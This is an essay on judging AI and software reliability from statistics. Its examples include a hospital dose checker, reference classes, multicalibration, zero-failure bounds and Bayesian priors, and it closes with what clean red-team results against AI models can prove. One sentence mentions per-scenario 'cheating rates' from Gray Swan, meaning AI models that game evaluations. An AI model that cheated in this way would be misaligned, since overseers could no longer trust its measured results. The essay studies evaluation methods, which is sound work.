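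That concession may matter more for the hospital than it does in court, because the hospital may not have to choose between accuracy and the other properties. In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod argues that beliefs based on machine learning can be reliable, modally safe and sensitive all at once. If two checkers have the same error rate, but one responds to the dose and the other uses a shortcut, the managers should choose the first even if they don't value sensitivity for its own sake, because the shortcut may stop working.

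In the thought experiment, the parents also know for certain how accurate each system is. Hospital managers have only estimates, and the properties that Enoch and colleagues call fetishes may help them judge which estimates to believe.

### What a statistical verdict does to incentives

Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, offer courts a practical reason to distrust bare statistics, even though the fetishism charge seems to leave courts with none. They think that a lack of sensitivity explains why people are suspicious of statistical evidence, but that the effect on people's incentives justifies the suspicion in law.

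In Gatecrasher, 70% of the spectators at a rodeo didn't pay. Suppose that a ticket costs 10 units and a court will order gatecrashers to pay 50. If the court relies on the percentage, it will find against John, a spectator, whatever he does. Buying a ticket would cost him 60 and sneaking in would cost him 50, so he is better off sneaking in. Now suppose that the court relies on a steward who correctly reports what a spectator did 70% of the time. John can expect to pay 35 if he sneaks in and 25 if he buys a ticket, including the risk that the steward is wrong. Relying on the steward therefore gives John a reason to buy a ticket, and relying on the percentage doesn't, even though the figure is 70% in both cases.

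This also explains why sensitivity and good incentives tend to go together. For John to have an incentive to pay at the gate, the court must be unlikely to find against him if he pays. Looking back from a later trial, the same condition is that the court would probably not have found against him if he had paid, which is what sensitivity requires.

The argument applies to the people who make and use the dose checker, but not directly to a doctor checking a dose, because what the doctor believes about a dose doesn't change whether it is wrong. Suppose the hospital buys dose checkers based on the average error rate across all such products. A developer will gain almost nothing by spending money to make its own product safer, just as John gains nothing by paying. If the hospital looks at each product's own record, the developer has a reason to improve, but mainly on whatever the test measures.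 A contract that makes the developer pay for each wrong dose would also give it a reason to prevent errors the test missed, and someone would have to investigate individual errors to enforce it.

The argument applies most directly when a system judges people who can change their behaviour. If a risk score like Loomis's depended entirely on facts a person can no longer change, behaving well would not improve it. But incentives can also favour using statistics. Ross points out that some employers in the asbestos cases refused to provide showers for workers covered in dust. If the workers could never have proved which employer made them ill, none of the employers would have had a legal reason to install showers.

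### What an affected person may claim

In the expected-cost argument, patients count only as cases where errors may occur. A patient might reply that the hospital also owes them, for example, a decision based on their own circumstances or a chance to object. Enoch and colleagues leave room for this reply, since their charge concerns purely epistemic values and they allow that people may have procedural rights worth some loss of accuracy.

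Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing an AI system's output, but they deny that it can morally justify a decision with serious consequences for someone. They argue that the person must be able to contest such a decision, and that someone must be answerable for it. A prisoner can't present new information to a risk-scoring model or reason with it about the score. They therefore want institutions to surround such models with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures.

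A hospital could name a pharmacist who can overrule the system and let patients question a dose. Someone who counts only expected costs would welcome these safeguards if they caught enough errors to justify the expense. Smart and colleagues think people are owed them even if they don't. The safeguards concern how the hospital handles an answer, not what kind of evidence supports it, so a hospital could provide them while using a purely statistical system, or fail to provide them while relying on an excellent eyewitness.

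*Data-driven decisions about individual patients* (2023) draws on the courtroom debate to argue that some AI tools that estimate whether a patient has a condition rely on purely statistical evidence, which makes it questionable to use them for allocating health resources. It adds that if this argument is sound, medicine may have to rethink its use of statistical evidence in general. That would be a drastic change. In the National Academies' *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019), a speaker describes evidence-based medicine as an "outside view", in which doctors predict what will happen to one patient from what happened to similar patients.

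The objection is much stronger for allocation than for checking doses. When a doctor checks a dose, the patient wants the dose to be right and is not competing with anyone. A policy that makes errors less likely serves that patient's interests, so it would be hard to understand why they would accept a higher risk to get a different kind of evidence. But suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care, and a tool ranks one lower because people of that age on that ward seldom benefit. That patient may be an exception, and if so, they bear all the harm of the error while someone else gets the bed. They can reasonably ask the hospital to look at their own condition first. The hospital should usually agree, since an examination is also likely to improve the estimate.

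The choice is hardest when further examination would be useless or take too long. The hospital must then choose by the statistics, by lottery or by some other rule, and if it ignores the statistics, more patients will probably die. A right to individual treatment strong enough to forbid using the statistics would harm those patients, who have claims of their own. It seems more plausible that people are entitled to a reasonable effort by the hospital to find out about them, and to a hearing if they think it has made a mistake.

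### Doubts about the model behind the number

Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, take a position between these two sides. They agree that courts should go by probability, but argue that a bare statistic usually supports a claim less strongly than it appears to, because it comes from a model that may be wrong. They call this further doubt meta-uncertainty. In stories like Blue Bus, readers are supposed to exclude it by accepting the percentages, but Steele and Colyvan suspect that readers still doubt them.

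One of their examples is the case of John Puckett. In 2004, investigators compared DNA from a murder committed in 1972 with 338,000 profiles in California's offender database, and only Puckett's matched. An expert put the chance that a random person would match at 1 in 1.1 million. Taken at face value, the match is 1.1 million times more probable if the DNA was Puckett's than if it was someone else's. But suppose that the laboratory would also report a false match in one comparison out of 1,000, because of contamination or a mix-up. The ratio becomes

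1 / (0.00000091 + 0.001) ≈ 1,000

The laboratory's errors now matter far more than the rarity of the profile, so improving the expert's figure to one in a billion would change almost nothing.

Eyewitnesses raise similar doubts, but everyone knows to ask whether a witness could see properly. A precise figure can distract people from such questions. Also, if a verdict rests on bare statistics and the model fails, nothing else supports the verdict. *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, also by Ross, shows how much difference more evidence can make. Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses and a rival runs the rest. Tyre marks at the scene match 90% of Blue Bus's buses and 5% of the rival's, and a hubcap found there matches 96% and 2%. If the two features are independent, the tyre marks raise the probability that Blue Bus was responsible from 75% to about 98%, and adding the hubcap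 raises it to 99.96%. Ross finds it hard to accept that a court should still refuse to find against the company, even though all the evidence is statistical.

Steele and Colyvan's account fits this example well. Even if the market share turned out to be worthless and each company was equally likely to be responsible at the start, the marks and hubcap would still give a probability of 99.9%. Ross doubts that protection against mistakes is the whole explanation, since we can stipulate that nobody made any. Steele and Colyvan don't claim that it is, and they don't offer their account as a solution to the lottery puzzle, where the odds are beyond dispute.

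For an AI evaluation, the doubts concern everything that has to be true for the measured rate to apply. In the hospital's case, the answers that it used for marking must have been correct, the test orders must resemble next year's orders, and the software must stay the same. Suppose the managers are 90% confident that all this is so and the error rate is 0.2%. If something is wrong, they think the rate would be about 2%. Their overall probability of error is then

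0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%

This is above the threshold of 0.25%, so checking every answer is now worthwhile. To justify leaving answers unchecked, the managers would have to be more than 97% confident in the evaluation. The system still appears better than the staff's 0.5%, so these doubts count only against using it unsupervised.

An evaluator who took meta-uncertainty seriously would look for checks that don't share the same weakness. A second team could mark the 10,000 answers again, which would guard against marking errors but not against unrepresentative orders. New orders from the hospital's own wards would help with that, but the results could still be wrong if the evaluators marked them with the same faulty reference table. Ten laboratories that get the same score on the same public benchmark have confirmed that the score is repeatable, but if the benchmark leaves out intensive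 care, none of their results cover it.

The evaluator would also report a range of reasonable error rates. Even if the test was otherwise perfect, 20 errors in 10,000 orders are compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.12% to 0.31% by the usual 95% standard, and that range includes the 0.25% threshold. Steele and Colyvan consider a similar problem in court, where some reasonable estimates of the probability of guilt are high enough to convict and others aren't. They leave open what the court should do, but note that a rule requiring every reasonable estimate to be high enough would fit people's misgivings about bare statistics.

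The hospital could adopt such a rule and check every answer until further tests had narrowed the range. At worst, this would waste some of the pharmacist's time. The rule works less well for deciding whether to use the system at all. A court in doubt can acquit, because the law deliberately favours the defendant. A hospital has no such option, since patients will receive doses whatever it decides. If the managers reject the system because it is worse than the staff on some reasonable estimate, they are trusting the staff's figure of 0.5%, which is also an estimate and may come from a much less careful test.

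## Which group of past cases the new case belongs to

An error rate, however carefully someone measures it, is the rate for some group of cases, and every case belongs to many groups. Suppose a doctor orders gentamicin, an antibiotic, for a child, and the hospital's dose checker approves the dose. The hospital's test offers four figures for the chance that the approval is wrong:

| Reference class | Test orders | Wrong answers | Error rate |
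|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Children's orders | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Gentamicin orders | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Gentamicin for children | 5 | 0 | 0% |

All four rates describe the test correctly, but they lead to different decisions. A pharmacist's check is worth its cost at 0.5% or 6%, but not at 0.2% or 0%. Deciding which group's rate to apply to a single case is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century.

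### Narrow classes and thin data

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, traces the most influential answer to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who proposed in 1949 using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His rule excludes the 0.2% figure, because children's orders form a narrower class and 200 of them are enough for a rough estimate. With 12 errors in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3% to 10%, and a check is worthwhile anywhere in that range.

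Having a pharmacist check only children's orders costs the hospital much less than checking every order or none. If 2% of next year's 100,000 orders are for children, as in the test, checking them costs 10,000 units. The about 80 errors left in adults' orders cost another 160,000, for a total of 170,000. Letting the system run alone costs 400,000, and checking everything costs 500,000.

But Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle whether to use the rate for children or the rate for gentamicin, because neither class contains the other. Gentamicin orders for children are a narrower class than either, but there are only five of them. If the checker got 30% of such orders wrong, it would still get all five right about one time in six, so its perfect score on them is very weak evidence that it is reliable.

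The narrowest class contains only the case itself. A court came close to using it for Charles Shonubi, the smuggler caught on his eighth trip. The court first estimated his total by multiplying the 427.7 grams of heroin he was caught with by eight. After a higher court rejected this, the next estimate relied on 117 other Nigerians caught smuggling at the same airport. Buchholz repeats the question of why these were the right people to compare him with. Comparing him with all smugglers at that airport would have given a different figure, and so would comparing him with other toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, where he worked.

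The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested dividing a class only by properties that make a difference. A property C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The right class is then the broadest one that contains the case and that no relevant property divides further. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses an incident that shows why this matters. A white woman at the historian John Hope Franklin's club in Washington held out her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so race was relevant to whether someone in the club was an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, and among people without a uniform, race was irrelevant.

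The hospital doesn't have enough data to apply Salmon's test to tonight's order, because five orders are too few to show whether gentamicin makes a difference for children. And as Roth and Tolbert point out, no finite record can show that a class is fully uniform, since there are always more ways to divide it.

Sometimes it is better to combine classes than to choose one. Roth and Tolbert repeat a version of Gatecrasher, due to the philosopher Bolinger, in which only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. But taken together, the figures show that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people, and only ten paid, so one of them must be both a scout and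 a Canadian, which only Alfred is. The example is meant to show that the evidence supports no single answer, and it would if eleven spectators had paid, because the figures would then no longer settle whether Alfred was one of them.

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes overcome the problem. They can use a huge number of facts about each case, which resembles using a very narrow class, yet they often predict new cases well even after fitting their training data perfectly. Roth and Tolbert disagree because equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person, and those networks can't all have found the right class for that person.

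### The generality problem

Reliabilists, who judge a belief by the success rate of the process that produced it, face a problem of the same form, known as the generality problem. When a doctor accepts tonight's answer, the process can be classified as believing the dose checker, believing it about a child, or believing it on a Tuesday. These types of process have different success rates, so reliabilists can't judge the doctor's belief until they choose which type to use.

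Picking the narrowest type would make the theory useless. A process that covers only tonight's answer is right either 100% or 0% of the time, so the doctor's belief would be justified whenever it was true. A less extreme example is a pupil who multiplies whole numbers by adding them. The method almost always fails, but it works for 2 × 2. Few people would say the pupil's answer is justified there because adding two and two is a perfectly reliable way to multiply them.

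Many proposed solutions define the process by what happens in the believer's mind, such as the evidence a person relies on or the mental steps that lead to the belief. A doctor who hasn't heard about the errors on children's orders and believes whatever the checker reports goes through the same mental steps for a child as for an adult. On these accounts, there is therefore only one process, with a success rate of 99.8%, and the doctor's belief about a child is as well justified as one about an adult.

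### Reliability over similar inputs

One way to avoid this result is to keep the broad process but measure its success only over inputs similar to the actual one. The main argument for doing so comes from image classifiers. A good classifier labels over 90% of ordinary test photographs correctly. It would do terribly over all possible images, partly because so many are meaningless static, which it would label too. Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. When Alcorn and colleagues (2019) turned pictures of vehicles to unusual angles, a classifier got 97% of the poses wrong, labelling an overturned school bus as a snowplough, for example. Still, someone who learns from the classifier that a picture shows an upright bus seems to have a justified belief. If so, the classifier's failures on static and overturned buses don't count against that belief, and reliabilists have to measure reliability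 over a smaller range of inputs.

That range can't simply be the cases the developers trained the system on or intended it for, because training data can omit common cases and developers can misjudge what a system is good at. The range of all normal inputs can also be too broad. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that programs for classifying faces by gender were right about 99% of the time for white men but as little as 65.3% of the time for the group with the worst results, though all these people had normal faces. A single accuracy rate for normal faces would be too low for the white men and far too high for the worst group, which is a reason to count only results for faces similar to the one being classified.

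The proposal also restricts the range by output. Classifiers tend to recognize hammers better than printers, so someone who sees the label "hammer" should want to know how well the classifier does on hammers. The range therefore includes pictures the classifier labels "hammer" and pictures of hammers that it labels as something else. Including those missed hammers seems wrong if the question is whether this label is correct, because the classifier didn't give them that label.

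It is hard to say what makes two inputs similar. One common measure adds up their differences:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ

Here *xₖ* and *x′ₖ* are the values of feature *k*, such as age or weight, in the two inputs. *mₖ* is how far that feature's values typically lie from their median. Dividing by *mₖ* stops a feature from dominating just because its values vary more.

For a twelve-year-old who weighs 55 kilograms, the most similar test orders by weight are for small adults, but the most similar by age are for other children. The adults are the better comparison if the checker fails on children because it mishandles low weights, and the other children are better if it fails because it uses a faulty table of children's limits. The formula gives age and weight equal importance unless someone changes it, and changing it sensibly requires knowing what causes the errors. This is Salmon's question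 about relevance again, and people can't answer it by looking at how similar the cases seem, as the single-pixel attacks on image classifiers show.

### One patient and many patients

Roth and Tolbert distinguish the problem for one individual from the problem at scale. The individual problem arises when someone belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other, as with children and gentamicin. The problem at scale arises when two models that assign a probability to every case match the known rates of all the same classes, but often give substantially different probabilities for the same case. A hospital that picked one of these models at random could make thousands of arbitrary decisions. Roth and Tolbert argue that data can largely solve the problem at scale but can't solve the individual problem.

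In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks of leaving. Suppose it has two such models and 1,000 patients whose outcomes it knows, and the models differ by more than five percentage points on 400 of them. With some invented numbers, the hospital can reconcile the models like this:

1. Divide the 400 patients into those to whom model A gives the higher risk, say 250, and those to whom model B does.
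2. Take the larger group and compare the models' average predictions. Suppose that A's average is 30% and B's is 10%.
3. Count how many of the 250 came back. If 70 did, the actual rate was 28%, so model B was 18 points too low.
4. Add 18 points to each of B's predictions for this group.
5. Compare the models again, and repeat until they disagree about only a few patients.

At least one model has to fail in step 3. The averages differ by more than five points, so the actual rate must be more than 2.5 points away from one of them. Step 4 then reduces the corrected model's average squared error, which measures how far its predictions are from the outcomes, by 0.18² × 250/1,000, or about 0.008. This error can't fall below zero, so the hospital can make only a limited number of corrections before the models mostly agree. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein,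 2022) proves this and shows that the amount of data required doesn't depend on how complicated the models are.

Roth and Tolbert give a bound on the number of examples which, leaving out constant factors, is

√E × ln(1/δ) / ε^3.5

where *E* is the models' squared error at the start, *δ* is the chance that the procedure fails, and *ε* is both the difference between predictions that the hospital will tolerate and the share of patients on whom it will tolerate a larger one. With *E* = 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, this comes to about 34,000 examples, which a large hospital could collect.

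The bound is much less encouraging for the dose checker. Models that put the risk of an error at 0.2% and 4% agree to within five points, but they imply opposite decisions about whether to call the pharmacist. If the hospital wanted agreement to within 0.1 points on 99.9% of orders, the formula would require data from about four billion orders, even with a starting error of only 0.002. This is a worst case, and the hospital might need far fewer. It could also aim for models that agree on whether to call. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension of the method, by Du and colleagues, that makes models agree on the best action for each person as well as on the prediction.

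### What multicalibration guarantees

A model is calibrated if its predictions match the outcomes on average. For example, of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% come back. But it could achieve this by overestimating the risk for men and underestimating it for women. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a stated collection. In Roth and Tolbert's version, every group *S* in the collection must satisfy

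|average prediction in S − actual rate in S| ≤ ε

The groups can overlap. They can also depend on the model's own predictions, as with "children to whom the model gives a 10% risk". One can always build a model that meets this condition. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but is larger if some groups are rare.

A hospital that uses multicalibration doesn't have to choose between the rate for children and the rate for gentamicin, because it can require a model to match both. But this still doesn't settle the risk for tonight's order. Here are two models of the risk that the dose checker is wrong:

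| Orders | Number | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin for children | 5 | 0% | 20% |
| Other children's orders | 195 | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Gentamicin for adults | 395 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Other adults' orders | 9,405 | 0.06% | 0.07% |

Apart from rounding, both models predict 12 errors for children, 2 for gentamicin and 20 overall, just as in the test. They are therefore perfectly multicalibrated for these three groups, but one gives tonight's order a risk of 0% and the other 20%. We can't tell from the five relevant test orders which model is right, because even a 20% error rate would produce no errors in five orders about a third of the time. Reconciliation doesn't help either, because the models disagree substantially on only five orders in 10,000.

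The hospital could collect more orders and add children on gentamicin to the list of groups. But some of those children will have kidney disease, and the same problem will arise for them. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) similarly points out that multicalibration can overlook groups that nobody chose in advance.

Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, a person about whom two reconciled models still disagree, and accept that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But few people will be in Kasey's position, so an institution can have experts examine those cases, or use whichever prediction is better for the person. The hospital could likewise ask a pharmacist to check any order on which its risk models disagree. This is a sensible use of limited staff, although it won't catch cases where both models make the same mistake.

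Even if the models agreed about everyone, their estimates might not match anyone's true probability. Roth and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No record of past rain could distinguish the two. The dose checker may be like the second world. If it always gives the same answer to the same order, tonight's answer was bound to be either right or wrong, and the 6% reflects how little the hospital knows about this order.

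Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, concludes that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. On this view, every probability is the output of some method of prediction, and people should choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases that interest them. For a set of *d* cases, calibration means that

p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d

where each *p* is a prediction and each *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If this holds for every set of cases with the same stakes, the expected costs add up to the actual total.

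That would let the managers compare policies for a year. It helps the child less, because for a single case the equation becomes *p* = *y*, which only a prediction of 0% or 100% can satisfy. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, has the same limitation, because the rate holds over many cases. The doctor should still act on the 6%, because the checker is clearly worse on children's orders and five correct answers are too few to show that gentamicin is an exception.

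### The mix of demands

The managers don't need to know which class tonight's order belongs to. Their decision covers every order in the coming year, so they need to know what mix of orders to expect. Software engineers call this the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands a system meets in actual use. The probability of failure on a random demand is then a weighted sum:

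P(failure) = Σₓ P(x) × F(x)

*P(x)* is the probability that the next demand is *x*, and *F(x)* is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. If the system's answers vary from one run to the next, *F(x)* is the probability that it fails on *x*. Nobody can list every possible order, so in practice the hospital would use groups:

0.02 × 6% + 0.98 × 0.08% ≈ 0.2%

The first number is the share of orders in the test that were for children. If 10% of a hospital's orders were for children, the same software's error rate would be about 0.67%, which is worse than the 0.5% the managers assume for their staff. At a children's hospital where 90% of orders were for children, it would be about 5.4%.

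Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability belongs to a system and its users together. Two people can run identical software and have very different chances of failure, because one often triggers a fault that the other rarely encounters. Fixing many bugs may therefore do little for most users. Zhao cites a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

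For language models, Zhao uses results from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, two sets of reading questions. It answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 55.2% of a set of multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Weighting these scores by the three mixes that the paper considers gives:

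| Share of multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The mix makes little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5's result but largely determines GPT-4o's. These mixes are illustrative and aren't based on data about what users ask. GPT-4o's 55.2% is also doubtful, because it is by far the lowest of four models' scores on that test, yet the paper ranks GPT-4o second elsewhere. But the mix would matter just as much for any model with such uneven scores.

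An evaluator who publishes only an average has already decided how much each scenario counts. A customer who had Gray Swan's cheating rate for each scenario, and not only the equally weighted average, could weight the scenarios to match their own work.

Weights also let evaluators test some kinds of demand more often than they occur in use. The hospital could test 5,000 children's orders instead of 200, which would give it a much better estimate of the 6%, and still count them as 2% of the total. But as Zhao notes, weighting can't make up for kinds of demand that the test left out, and a profile that is accurate today may not fit next year's orders.

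### The same request in different words

An operational profile may treat two requests as the same demand even though a system handles them differently. For example, a language model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's accessibility as the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile shows how this share varies across the questions in a test.

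Models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they answer a question across wordings. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while another answers every question correctly in 60% of its wordings. If someone asks a question in five randomly chosen wordings, the first model has a 60% chance of getting all five right. The second has only a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of getting all five right, but a 99% chance of getting at least one right.

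Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks, using paraphrases that one language model wrote and others checked. Two of Meta's Llama models had averages within 0.1 points of each other on a general knowledge test, but one was 10 points more likely to get all five wordings of a question right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right. On a set of mathematics problems, four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of one another, yet the share of problems they solved in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. Across the benchmarks, 118 pairs of models had nearly equal averages. In about half of these pairs, which model did better depended on whether one correct answer in five was enough or all five had to be correct.

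Language models can also give different answers to the same wording, but this doesn't account for the results. On one test, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when the wording changed.

The average is still the right figure for a doctor who asks a question once, in no special wording. The profile matters more to managers whose staff will ask the same thing in many ways and need a correct answer each time. However, Faghih and colleagues count every paraphrase equally, while the hospital's doctors may nearly always use the same two or three wordings. Zhao therefore wants evaluators to estimate how often users choose each one.

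A doctor who is unsure about tonight's answer could also ask the checker again in different words. If it approves the dose under one wording and rejects it under another, one of the answers must be wrong. This gives the doctor a reason to call the pharmacist that no error rate from past orders could provide.

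## What a record without failures shows about rare, severe failure

Regrouping and reweighting test results helps only if the tests contain some failures. The hospital has 20 wrong answers, but none of them was fatal. For fatal errors it has only a clean record, meaning a series of tests or uses in which the failure of interest did not occur. A clean record does not rule out fatal errors, so the managers need to know how high the rate could still be.

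### The zero-failure bound

As before, if fatal errors are independent and occur on a proportion *p* of orders, the chance that *n* test orders include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a statistician rejects any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

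For 10,000 clean orders, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the hospital's 100,000 orders next year would include about 30 fatal errors. The record doesn't rule out that many, though it gives no reason to expect them. For children, the hospital has only 200 test orders, so the bound is about 1.5%. The hospital expects 2,000 children's orders next year, so the record is compatible with about 30 fatal errors among children alone.

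The 95% in "95% upper bound" means that if the true rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, a record without failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This figure is easy to misread as the probability that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000.

The deployment claim the managers want is that the year will pass without a fatal error. For this to be at least 95% probable, the rate of fatal errors has to be below about 5 in 10 million orders. To lower the upper bound on the rate that far, the hospital would need about 5.8 million test orders without a fatal error, or 58 years' worth.

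### Predicting the next year

Bayesian statisticians calculate the probability of a clean year directly. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each value of *p* seemed before the tests, and adjust it by how well each value predicted the results. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean orders, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

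∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵐ × (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 10,000 clean tests, the next order has a 99.99% chance of containing no fatal error. The chance that there is no fatal error is 50% over the next 10,000 orders and 9% over the next 100,000. To make a clean year 95% probable, the hospital would need 1.9 million clean tests. This is fewer than the 5.8 million needed using the upper bound, because this calculation averages over all possible error rates, while the upper bound is the highest error rate consistent with the record.

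Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. A program that has run 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

### How much depends on the prior

A uniform prior is hard to defend for the dose checker. It implies that, before the tests, there was only a 0.01% chance of a fatal error rate below 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that the managers have studied the design and think there is a 50% chance it contains no fatal defect. If there is a defect, they treat every fatal error rate as equally likely. The probability of a clean year then rises from 9% to 99.99%.

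This is far too optimistic. Most of the rates that the managers treat as equally likely are so high that the tests would almost certainly have exposed them. The managers give almost no weight to the possibility that should worry them, a defect too rare for the tests to catch. They chose the distribution for convenience, without ever judging such a defect improbable.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as the 50%, and then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst prediction. For the hospital, that prior assigns the other 50% to a defect that causes a fatal error on about 1 order in 34,000. The tests would miss such a defect about three times in four, but it would cause around three fatal errors in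 the year.

| Belief before the tests | Chance of a year without a fatal error |
|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 9% |
| 50% no fatal defect, otherwise every rate equally likely | 99.99% |
| 50% no fatal defect, otherwise the worst possible rate | 60% |

With the prior in the last row, the chance of a clean year was already 53% before any tests, and ten thousand clean orders raised it by only seven percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing when they asked what prior would give software a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure after a clean test of a thousand hours. One such prior already put the chance at 46% before the test.

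An assessor can't reuse the worst prior for a different question. If the managers wanted the expected number of fatal errors instead of the chance of a clean year, the worst defect would have a rate of about 1 in 7,800, and they should expect up to 2.8 fatal errors. If they kept the rate of 1 in 34,000, they would expect only 1.2 and think their estimate was cautious. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake always makes the result too optimistic.

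The method also provides no way to check whether the 50% is right. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, built and checked the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Such records are usually short. If a way of building software had succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, the uniform prior would give an eleventh success a probability of 11/12, or 92%. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that even that much evidence exists for most software methods.

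### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers encountered these limits decades ago with aircraft software. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this isn't excessive. If a critical system only just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft may have many critical systems.

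In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure was over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't shorten the wait for sufficient evidence enough, because the most common faults appear first and each later repair removes a rarer one. After 40 failures, a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini had run for 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it had run for 70 times that average. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair may no longer apply.

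Another strategy is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in about one hour in ten billion. But Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate might be one in ten million, and that a hundred-year test would probably show no joint failures at either rate. Experiments with less reliable programs found many more joint failures than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A second dose checker, built by another company, may well make its mistakes on the same children's orders as the first.

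Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly, such as the dose checker, which receives an order about every five minutes. If it takes a tenth of a second to answer, it could work through 5.8 million test orders in a week. The hospital's problem is finding that many realistic orders and establishing which answers would be fatal. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

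### What a clean benchmark shows

Red-team tests of AI models try to provoke harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what a developer may conclude when no prompt in such a test succeeds.

If a model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts, the chance that 299 prompts produce none is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, keeping that probability below 5% requires 2,995 prompts. A model with that rate would produce no harmful responses to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, 59% of the time.

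The arithmetic is correct, but "false certification" could be misread. The term refers to the chance that a model with a 1% harm rate passes, which differs from the chance that a model that has passed has a 1% harm rate. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 299 clean prompts, the chance that the rate is 1% is still 18%.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed harm. The comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which is how probable a result is on one hypothesis divided by how probable it is on another. For a harm rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05%, the ratio for 520 clean prompts is

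(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

For one harm among the 520 prompts, it is

2 × (0.999/0.9995)⁵¹⁹ ≈ 1.54

Kaur converts these ratios into bits, where one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. The clean result provides 0.375 bits and the single harm 0.625, so a single harm is stronger evidence against the model being the safer one than a clean run is for it.

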